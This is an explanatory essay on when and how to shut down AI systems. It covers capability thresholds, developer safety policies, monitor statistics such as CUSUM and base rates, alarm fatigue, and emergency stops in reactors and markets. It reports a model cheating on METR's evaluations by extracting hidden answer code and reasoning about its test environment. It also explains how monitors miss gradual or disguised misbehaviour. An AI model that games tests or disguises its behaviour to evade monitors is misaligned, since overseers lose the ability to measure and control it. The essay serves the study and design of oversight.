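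The developer could also set a lower threshold. To keep the measure below a dangerous level in the worst case, it would have to set the threshold at about 30 per cent of that level, or 15 per cent if the test gives readings that are too low. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. A low threshold also stops models that are far from dangerous, and the developer has to weigh that drawback against the risk of stopping too late.

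The steady doubling is an assumption. A real capability may level off. It may also jump when someone gives the model a new tool, which would make any calculated margin unreliable. Doubling the measured value also does not necessarily double the harm.

### Reading the gauge

The factor of 2 in the example is small compared with a disagreement from June 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was trying to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It uses the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

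GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
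| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

If a regulator had set a limit of 24 hours, the usual method would put the model below it and the other two would put it above. The confidence interval for the usual method includes values above and below the limit. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every 4 months, like the invented risk measure, that gap would equal about 18 months of progress.

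METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of its rivals. An evaluator can therefore reach a sensible judgement without a reliable measurement, but a company that dislikes the judgement can dispute it more easily than it could dispute a pressure reading.

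OpenAI had a similar difficulty with Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a Critical level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened."

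On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but a perfect score shows only that a model's ability is at least as high as the test can measure. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

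Going from "cannot rule out" to "meets" took 25 days, but OpenAI acted before the second finding. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A rule that takes effect when a company cannot rule out a danger removes much of the decision time *d*, though it will sometimes restrict a model that proves harmless.

For biological weapons, the uncertainty has lasted longer. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

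### What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy, published in 2023 as a set of if-then commitments, contained something close to a kill switch for the company's own AI development. If a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would pause development and deployment unless it had matching safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger".

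Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. A later revision made explicit that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

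Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Another reason was that its thresholds were ambiguous. The company had hoped that crossing one would persuade rivals and governments to act, but it could make only a weak case to them when it was unsure whether it had crossed one.

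Williams and Freund report a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It added that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk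 of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy didn't require one for a model below the threshold.

How much the change matters depends on how firm the old promise was. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, at first only in an extreme emergency and later if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they also think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny. Both views seem right, since the promise probably would not have stopped Anthropic by itself but did give outsiders something definite to hold the company to.

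### Thermostats and reactor trips

An engineer could fairly object that on/off controls govern continuous processes all the time. A simple thermostat controls a room's smoothly changing temperature by switching a boiler on or off. It usually has two thresholds, for example on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't switch at every small fluctuation. A nuclear reactor's power also varies continuously, and an automatic trip shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a set value.

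This strong objection defeats the simplest version of the argument from gradual change. People can choose a good cutoff even when a process has no natural one, just as they accept 19 degrees although it is arbitrary.

Binary control works in these cases because three conditions hold. Instruments measure the dangerous quantity itself, or something tightly linked to it by physics. Engineers know how quickly the quantity can change and what will happen after the control acts. Finally, the control is faster than the process. In a reactor, for example, a small share of the neutrons appear some time after the atoms split, which in normal operation slows changes in power enough for mechanical control rods to keep up.

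With those three things, an engineer can calculate a margin. The set value must be far enough below the true limit to cover the instrument's error and any change during the delay. This calculation uses the overshoot formula in reverse, in a case where the delay is short compared with the doubling time and *b* is known and close to 1.

AI meets the first condition for some dangers. A monitor can record, for example, that an agent has opened a forbidden network connection. But evaluators have to infer capability from tests, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. METR also wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. A drop in observed undesirable behavior could therefore come from a safer model or a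 more dangerous one.

The dynamics are only partly known. When Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer, it observed that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It thought the lack of precise predictions posed little risk for the time being, though they might become necessary later. There is no agreed measure of society's dependence on AI, so its growth cannot be plotted.

Developers are making some of their controls very fast. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a *token*, a word or fragment of a word. The detectors pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Staff then have half an hour after a highest-priority alert to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity.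 This system, the nearest thing in AI to a reactor trip, uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors, and it may still be too slow for an attack that succeeds in minutes.

On/off control is a reasonable way to deal with an agent that breaks a clear rule on a computer its operator controls. It is much less suitable for deciding when a model has become too capable, because capability is measured indirectly, and measuring it can take longer than building the next model. It hardly applies to dependence, since switching off a system people rely on does not restore the skills they have lost.

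### Graded response

The other reply is to replace the single line with a *graded response*, in which an overseer slows, restricts or suspends a system before shutting it down completely. A mild measure does less harm if the alarm is false, so the overseer can take it earlier and on weaker evidence.

OpenAI built some of this into Astra. Its monitors can slow, pause or stop a task that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may be able to review the suspicious action and let the task continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A brief interruption is easier to accept than losing access to the whole model.

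OpenAI's response to the Critical finding was also a matter of degree. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published two days after *Path to Astra*, announced the model's release with stronger protections, and OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI did not stop when this model crossed the Critical line. The protections may or may not have been adequate, but the name "Critical" could easily give the public the impression that crossing the line means stopping.

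Early steps can make up for slow tests. In the invented example, suppose the developer adds a first threshold at a quarter of the original line and restricts the model when the measure reaches it, which happens 8 months before the measure reaches the line. In the worst case, the developer takes 7 months to respond, and the restrictions are in place when the measure is at 84 per cent of the line. If the restrictions also slow growth so that the measure doubles every 8 months, it would grow 1.8-fold during a further delay of 7 months, instead of 3.4-fold.

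The benefit depends on an accurate test. If the test gives half the true value, the restrictions start 3 months after the measure crosses the original line, when it is already at about 1.7 times that level.

Each step also needs its own threshold, so a control with four steps may create four disputes over thresholds instead of one. In 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its current policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder versions of the safeguards for automated research, but it does not specify where to set them.

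A series of mild measures can also postpone a shutdown indefinitely. A company that has slowed a model, restricted its tools and added a monitor can usually think of another restriction to try, and each will seem reasonable after the one before. At some point, the company still has to decide whether to stop the system. If it has not fixed that point in advance, it will have to choose it when its customers depend on the model and its staff have grown used to the warnings.

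## How are false alarms traded against late shutdown?

A company that sets a shutdown threshold in advance has to choose how sensitive to make it. Better evidence can reduce both needless and late shutdowns, but with a given monitor, reducing one increases the other. Much of the choice is arithmetic, but the rest depends on how people react to repeated false alarms.

### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

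Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, and ten of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. With these invented numbers, an average day looks like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

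Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts (0.9 per cent) are real. OpenAI gives its teams 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If staff spend that long on each alert, they need about 500 hours a day, which is a full day's work for 63 people.

The monitor makes a mistake on only one harmless session in a thousand, so this result surprises most people. But harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one, and a tiny share of a huge number can still be large. The proportion of sessions that are dangerous is the *base rate*, and people who ignore it commit the *base-rate fallacy*. Bayes's rule, which Lupia and McCubbins used for reports from outsiders, takes the base rate into account:

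**P(danger | alert) = (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009**

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to software that looks for hackers. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, with two attempted break-ins that leave traces in about ten records each. If the software raises 100 false alarms a day, at most 2 alarms in 102 are real, or about 2 per cent. Most alarms can be false even when attacks are more common. If one connection in a hundred is an attack and the detector is right 90 per cent of the time, about 92 per cent of its alarms are false, according to the slides for the University of Texas' *Intrusion Detection* lecture.

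Catching more of the dangerous sessions hardly raises the share of alerts that are real. If the invented monitor caught all ten, only 10 of its 1,010 alerts would be real, which is still about 1 per cent. Cutting the false flags to a tenth would raise the share to 8 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only one harmless session in about 110,000. Axelsson found a similar requirement, roughly one false alarm per 100,000 events, and doubted that detectors could meet it while still catching most attacks.

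A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower program re-examines every alert, keeping 90 per cent of the real ones and only 1 per cent of the false ones. Staff would then see about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones a day, but the company would miss two dangerous sessions a day instead of one. This calculation assumes that the two programs make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading chain of thought, the second will often repeat the first one's error.

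An alert is more likely to be real when danger is more common. If 1,000 of the million sessions were dangerous, 47 per cent of the alerts would be real, so staff testing a model that has already broken out once should take an alert much more seriously. For a new model, nobody may know the base rate. If anything from 1 to 1,000 sessions in a million could be dangerous, the chance that an alert is real is between 0.09 and 47 per cent.

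The absence of an alarm is weak reassurance. Fewer than one in 900,000 of the unflagged sessions is dangerous, but this is mostly because dangerous sessions are rare. A broken monitor that never flagged anything would still be right about 999,990 sessions in a million.

### How sure should someone be before stopping?

An alarm that is probably false may still justify a shutdown if the possible loss is large enough. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop, and *L* the loss that a timely stop would avert, after subtracting what the stop itself costs. Someone who stops the system has a probability of 1 − *p* of having wasted *C*. Someone who lets it run has a probability *p* of suffering *L*. On average, stopping is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

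**stop when p > C / (C + L)**

If a needless stop costs $10 million and failing to stop a real danger costs $10 billion, the break-even probability of danger is 10/10,010, or about 0.1 per cent. A company that stopped the system whenever the probability was higher than this would do so even when it was 99.8 per cent sure that nothing was wrong.

An alert from the invented monitor has a 0.9 per cent chance of being real, nine times the break-even level. If the company followed the rule literally, it would shut down its whole service at each of its thousand daily alerts. But it could use a cheaper control, such as suspending only the flagged session. If that cost $10 and could avert a loss of $100,000, the break-even probability would be 0.01 per cent. Because the break-even level differs between controls, a graded response can begin on weak evidence with a control that costs little.

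The company could also check the alarm before stopping the service, depending on the time budget. Let *q* be the probability that a real danger does irreversible harm during the check, and assume that the check always gives the right answer. For an alert with a 0.9 per cent chance of being real, waiting has an expected cost of about $89 million times *q*. Stopping at once has an expected cost of about $9.9 million, because the alarm is probably false. The two are equal when *q* is 11 per cent. If a real attack would probably take days, the company should check first. If it could succeed in minutes, the company should stop the service and check afterwards.

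Firms that monitor for hackers face the same choice. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

The break-even rule treats each alarm as if it were the only one. A company that stops whenever the probability is exactly 0.1 per cent will make 999 needless stops for each justified one. Those needless stops will cost $10 billion in total, as much as the justified one saves. But a company would probably not tolerate hundreds of needless shutdowns while it waited for the real emergency, and the rule leaves out the trust lost with each one.

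People don't agree on how large some losses are. If they treat human extinction as an infinite loss, the break-even probability falls to zero. Under the rule, they would then have to stop every system that carries any risk, however small, and couldn't use the rule to tell a good reason to stop from a bad one.

The cost of a shutdown and the loss from a disaster may also fall on different people. If the developer would bear only 1 per cent of the $10 billion loss, it would weigh the $10 million cost of a shutdown against $100 million. Its break-even probability would then be about 9 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for society as a whole. If a shutdown also costs the developer's customers $40 million, society's break-even probability rises to 0.5 per cent. An official who will be blamed for a disaster but never has to pay for a shutdown may instead stop the system too readily.

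Finally, the rule needs a value for *p*. Few people can tell a 0.05 per cent chance from a 0.2 per cent chance by judgement, yet the rule leads to opposite decisions for the two.

### Adding up evidence over time

A monitor can combine evidence from several observations, and several slightly suspicious events in a row can be stronger evidence than one very suspicious event. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a way of adding them up, now called *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) survey CUSUM and the many rules derived from it in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*.

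CUSUM uses *likelihood ratios*. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the danger has begun, divided by its probability if everything is normal. Suppose 10 per cent of dangerous sessions open a password file, but only 1 per cent of normal ones do. Opening the file has a ratio of 10. Independent ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm is positive when an observation points towards danger and negative when it points away. The monitor then follows a simple procedure:

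1. Calculate the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation.
2. Add it to a running total.
3. If the total has fallen below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the total has reached a threshold *h*, raise the alarm.

In symbols, where *x* is the new observation:

**new total = max(0, old total + ln[P(x | danger) / P(x | normal)])**

The reset keeps a long quiet period from hiding a later danger. Without it, a month of normal behaviour would build up a large negative total, which any new evidence of danger would first have to cancel.

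A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives an example with 15 random measurements. The first seven come from a process that averages 50, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5. The average then rises to about 56.5. An alarm that fires when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from 50 never goes off. CUSUM, set to detect a rise of one standard deviation, keeps a running total. Each measurement adds its distance above 50, in standard deviations, minus 0.5. The eighth measurement is 59.8, which raises the total from 0.14 to 1.59. After four more high values the total is 5.91, above the threshold of 5, so CUSUM raises the alarm at the fifth measurement after the change.

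On average, this CUSUM takes 10.4 measurements to detect a rise of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for the simple alarm. It also gives fewer false alarms, one per 465 measurements instead of one per 370. The simple alarm detects a sudden jump of three standard deviations slightly faster, in 2.0 measurements instead of 2.6, so engineers often run both.

### What fewer false alarms cost in delay

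Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer. When nothing is wrong, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least *e*^*h*, where *e* is about 2.718. A company that wants at most one false alarm per 1,000 observations on average can set *h* to ln 1,000, or about 6.9. For one per million, doubling *h* to about 13.8 is enough.

Once the danger begins, the total rises by an average of *D* per observation. *D* is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change, and it measures how much information each observation carries. The total has to climb to *h* in steps of about *D*, so:

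**average delay ≈ h / D**

If a measurement follows a bell curve and the danger raises its average by *m* standard deviations, *D* is *m*²/2. A rise of one standard deviation gives a *D* of 0.5, and a rise of 0.1 standard deviations gives 0.005.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, considered rules that keep false alarms below a chosen rate and measured each by its average delay in the worst case. He proved that none can do substantially better than Page's when false alarms are very rare, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, explains. Making the trade-off much milder therefore requires more informative observations rather than a cleverer rule.

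The shortcut *h*/*D* overstates the delay, and for faint signals it does so badly. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives exact formulas for a continuously observed signal, and they produce the figures in the last column:

| Size of change | Average gap between false alarms | Delay by the shortcut | Delay by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1,000 observations | 14 | 10 |
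| 1 standard deviation | 1,000,000 observations | 28 | 24 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,000 observations | 1,400 | 240 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,000,000 observations | 2,800 | 1,500 |

The shortcut goes wrong because *e*^*h* is only a minimum. When the monitor is set to detect a faint change, each observation moves the total very little, and a threshold of 6.9 would produce a false alarm about once per 200,000 observations. A company that can accept one false alarm per 1,000 observations can use a much lower threshold and detect the danger sooner.

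Making false alarms a thousand times rarer delays shutdown by 14 more observations when the signal is clear, and by about 1,260 when it is faint. A company with clear evidence can therefore have few false alarms and still shut down with little delay, while one with faint evidence has to accept either many more false alarms or a much later shutdown.

In an example from Xie and colleagues, a change of 0.1 was too faint to see in a plot of the raw data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it after 60 observations, but lowering the threshold to 1 caused a false alarm long before the change. The detection after 60 observations was lucky, since Moustakides's formula gives an average of about 230 for a threshold of 2. Xie and colleagues note that 60 observations take two months at one a day and one second at 60 a second. A delay of ten observations is therefore tolerable for a monitor that reads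 an agent's every command, but an evaluator who tests a model's capabilities every six months would need five years to collect ten.

Some AI failures give a strong signal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect the point in a reply where a language model starts making things up. It estimates that the measurements it takes from the model carry about 3.5 units of information per token, seven times as much as the rise of one standard deviation. At that rate, a detector that gives one false alarm per 100 tokens needs at least 1.3 tokens to notice the change. But it would also give several false alarms in a long reply. Even one false alarm per million observations can be too many. At that rate, a monitor that checks every step of a million daily sessions, each 100 steps long, will produce 100 false alarms a day.

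### When the mathematics stops applying

These results assume that a system switches at one moment from one known pattern of behaviour to another, and that observations are independent of each other. AI systems can violate all of these assumptions.

When the change is gradual, the early observations contain almost no information about it. Suppose a measurement drifts upwards by a hundredth of a standard deviation per observation. Even a monitor designed for that exact rate of drift needs about 75 observations to collect as much evidence as it would get from 14 observations after a sudden rise of one standard deviation. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline may do far worse. Companies have good reason to update the baseline, since customers' habits change. But if the monitor compares each observation with the average of the previous 20, the drift will never produce a difference of much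 more than 0.1 standard deviations, so it could continue for a long time without looking unusual.

The pattern of the danger may also be unknown, and CUSUM can't calculate the ratios without it. A monitor built to find a rise of one standard deviation subtracts 0.5 from each measurement. If the real danger raises the average by only 0.4, the total tends to fall by 0.1 per observation, and the alarm will go off only when chance produces a run of high values. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) partly addresses this by estimating the new pattern from recent data while the monitor is running. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) instead designs the monitor for the hardest case within a range of possible patterns, though this usually means a longer delay than if the monitor were built for the true pattern. Neither method helps if the danger doesn't affect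 anything the monitor measures.

Observations of an agent are rarely independent. An unusual but harmless job may produce fifty odd-looking commands, and a simple CUSUM would count them as fifty separate pieces of evidence. More complicated models can allow for this if engineers understand how the commands are related.

A system that behaves differently when watched is a more serious problem. Halving the visible change reduces *D* to a quarter and makes the shortcut delay four times as long. If the dangerous behaviour looks exactly like normal behaviour, *D* is zero and the monitor can't detect it however many observations it collects. Moustakides argues that Lorden's worst-case measure is the right one when earlier observations may influence the moment of change. That measure therefore covers an agent that waits for the best time to misbehave, but not one that then disguises its misbehaviour.

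One practical way to manage this tradeoff is to collect more data after the first alarm. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a procedure in which a CUSUM alarm triggers data collection at the fastest possible rate until the alarm subsides or someone stops the process. After a first alarm, an AI company could record all of an agent's actions instead of a sample. Comparing several different sensors, as in nuclear reactors, can also reduce false alarms.

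### How people respond to frequent false alarms

The calculations so far assume that somebody acts on the alarm, but hospitals have long dealt with staff who don't. *Alarm fatigue* means becoming less responsive after hearing too many alarms. Most of the research on it concerns bedside monitors in intensive care units.

Estimates of how many of these alarms are false vary widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research that puts the share at 86 to 99.5 per cent, with 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that recorded an average of 950 to 987 alarms a day, of which 15.3 per cent were false and 70.8 per cent valid.

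Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as false. A patient's oxygen level may really fall and then recover within seconds. The alarm is accurate, but the nurse has nothing to do. This would explain how most alarms could be valid in one study while, according to figures in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, only 5 to 13 per cent lead to any clinical response. The same paper puts the time nurses spend responding to alarms at 35 per cent of their working hours. AI reviewers will get the same kind of alert when a monitor correctly detects an unusual action by an agent and the action turns out to be harmless.

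Staff cope by responding slowly to alarms, ignoring them, or silencing and disabling them, which can be dangerous, as *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 566 alarm-related patient deaths. The count doesn't establish how many of these patients would have lived with fewer false alarms, since an alarm can fail for other reasons. But both the agency and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue, and the Commission made safer alarm systems a national goal for 2014.

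Counting alarms does not show how staff react to them. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied nurses' reactions in a neonatal unit with a questionnaire and video monitoring, in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*. An AI company could study its own reviewers in a similar way, by timing their work and inserting test alerts to which it already knows the answer.

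Even people who have time to check an alarm may ignore it because earlier ones were false. This is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Axelsson thought the security officer in his imaginary office would soon learn to ignore alarms, even though he could in theory investigate every one, but this was Axelsson's opinion and not an experimental result. He also mentioned advice from security circles that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when guards are used to false alarms.

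Hiring more reviewers helps if they are overworked, but not if they disbelieve the alerts. If their disbelief is strong enough, they can find more dangerous sessions with a less sensitive monitor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers properly investigate only 40 per cent of the thousand daily alerts. The monitor flags nine of the ten dangerous sessions, but the reviewers find fewer than four of them. A second monitor flags only six of the dangerous sessions, along with 50 harmless ones. If reviewers investigate 95 per cent of its alerts, they find between five and six dangerous sessions.

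Software can review some of the alerts without getting tired. But real emergencies are rare, so most of the alerts it passes on may still be false alarms. Its designers may also set it to dismiss a type of alert that has always been harmless so far.

### How many needless stops are acceptable?

People who would accept many false alarms usually fear a loss that cannot be reversed, such as extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for governments to build an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and they think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course. If the switch is pressed too late, they write, "humanity loses", but after a needless halt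 people can restart their systems and learn from the mistake.

A false alarm could do harm by triggering a worldwide halt of the kind Barnett and Scher have in mind, which could last for decades and delay whatever good AI would have done. They acknowledge that false alarms could be harmful, suggest building several levels of intervention, and leave the right balance between false and missed alarms as an open research question.

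The opposing argument is that needless shutdowns destroy the authority to order one. A shutdown order works only if someone still has the power to give it and people obey it. After a few expensive mistakes, a board may take that power away or engineers may build a way around the control, leaving the organisation with Schelling's disconnected alarm.

The break-even rule can include this effect. Suppose each needless stop lowers the chance that people will obey the next justified order by one percentage point, and that such an order will certainly be needed one day to avert a $10 billion loss. Each needless stop then has a hidden cost of $100 million, ten times its direct cost, which raises the break-even probability from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. An alert with a 0.9 per cent chance of being real no longer justifies a shutdown. If the chance of obedience falls by only a tenth of a point, the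 break-even probability is 0.2 per cent, and the company should still shut the system down in response to that alert.

False alarms may leave people unwilling to stop when the danger is real, and including this effect changes the argument from irreversible loss. In the simple rule, a larger loss always lowers the break-even probability, which reaches zero for an infinite loss. But if a needless stop removes 1 per cent of the protection against that same loss, the harm it does grows with the loss, and the break-even probability never falls below about 1 per cent. Someone who fears extinction therefore has a strong reason to care about false alarms.

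The tradeoff therefore depends heavily on how much a needless shutdown reduces obedience to later orders, and we can't get that number from the hospital studies. A nurse hears hundreds of alarms and can easily ignore one, whereas a company might shut down its whole service once a year, and its managers would remember the shutdown and what it cost. They could easily lose confidence in whoever ordered it, even though they wouldn't become numb to shutdowns. But they might forgive a mistake if the evidence had been reasonable and the service had come back quickly. An automatic cutoff depends less on obedience because nobody has to follow an order at the time, though managers can still have it removed afterwards.

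Those who favour early stopping can also reply that waiting for better evidence can weaken a safety team's authority too. If the team has never stopped a system, nobody may know how to carry out its order to stop, or believe that it would give one. Occasional stops that turn out to be needless can serve as practice, provided they are short.

The two positions conflict least over small stops, such as suspending one session, and most over stops that affect many people for a long time. If a government halted all frontier training because of a false alarm, the legislature might remove its power to order another halt before the next alarm came.

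## How have emergency stops worked in reactors, markets and oil drilling?

Other industries have dealt with false alarms and late shutdowns for decades, and official investigators have examined some of their emergency stops in detail. Chinese regulators withdrew an emergency stop for the stock market four trading days after introducing it.

### Trips and voting sensors

Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have automatic shutdowns called *trips*. A reactor trip inserts control rods into the core, where they absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. *Emergency Protection of the Reactor*, an account of Chernobyl's safety systems, also describes signals that reduced the reactor's power without fully shutting it down.

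Engineers judge a trip by how likely it is to fail to act when the danger is real (*failure on demand*) and how often it causes a shutdown when there is no danger (a *spurious trip*). The first is a missed alarm and the second is a false alarm. Adjusting a single sensor makes one error less likely and the other more likely, but engineers can reduce both by using several sensors.

Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of dangers and fires falsely 1 per cent of the time, and the sensors fail independently. The results depend on how many of them have to agree before the process stops:

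| Rule for stopping | Missed dangers | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If either of two sensors can stop the process, both have to fail for a danger to get through, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01. But each can also cause a false trip. Requiring both to agree reverses the two figures. With three sensors and a majority vote, a danger gets through only if at least two fail:

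**3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%**

The same calculation applies to false trips, so both errors become about 34 times rarer than with one sensor. Engineers can also take one of the three sensors out for repair while the other two keep working.

These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. They may not, because one technician may have calibrated all three wrongly, or they may share a power supply. Suppose one in ten of each sensor's misses has a cause that disables all three at once. Each sensor still misses 1 per cent of dangers, but the majority vote now misses about 0.12 per cent, four times as many as before. If any one of the three can stop the process, the miss rate rises far more, from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Adding more sensors of the same kind would not bring it below that.

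An emergency stop for the US stock market has a similar weakness. It depends on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, which the computers that watch it can read from three data feeds. All three feeds carry the same calculation, so a mistake in it would appear in every feed. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges and trading firms, recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the index. Three AI monitors built on the same language model would probably share blind spots in the same way.

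### Chernobyl's shutdown button

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep some of the cooling pumps running. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* puts the start of the test at 1:23:04 a.m. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, which was supposed to shut the reactor down by driving in the control rods. Three seconds later, instruments signalled that power was rising dangerously fast, and within seconds the reactor exploded.

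The rods' design helps to explain this. Below its neutron-absorbing part, each manual rod carried a long section of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. According to *Part 7* of the blog Chernobyl Critical, 164 of these rods were fully raised when the operator pressed the button, with their graphite in the middle of the core and 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed out this water and sped up the reaction in the bottom of the core before the absorbing parts were far enough in to slow it.

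The rods were also slow. A data sheet from HWiNFO gives their insertion time as 18 seconds, so after three seconds they had travelled about a sixth of the way. According to an operating log note reproduced in Nuclear Engineering International, there were severe shocks and the rods stopped before reaching their lower limit.

Specialists disagree about whether the button started the surge. The World Nuclear Association describes another explanation, in which slower, slightly warmer cooling water began to boil at the bottom of the core. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in this type of reactor boiling increased the power, which caused more boiling. In that case, the surge had already begun when the operator pressed the button, and the rods added to it.

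Early accounts mostly blamed the operators, partly for disabling automatic trips. A later international review withdrew or played down most of these accusations and gave more weight to the design. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the operators' documents never warned them that the emergency system could do the opposite of its job when too few rods were in the core. He had been convicted over the accident and had an obvious interest in saying so, but the rod design supports his account of the physics.

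The same button would have shut the reactor down if enough rods had already been in the core. A successful test in ordinary conditions could therefore have given false reassurance that the button would work in the conditions of that night. Engineers have to test an emergency stop in the conditions where people are likely to need it. Stopping an idle AI agent, for example, doesn't show what will happen to a company's records if someone stops the agent halfway through moving them.

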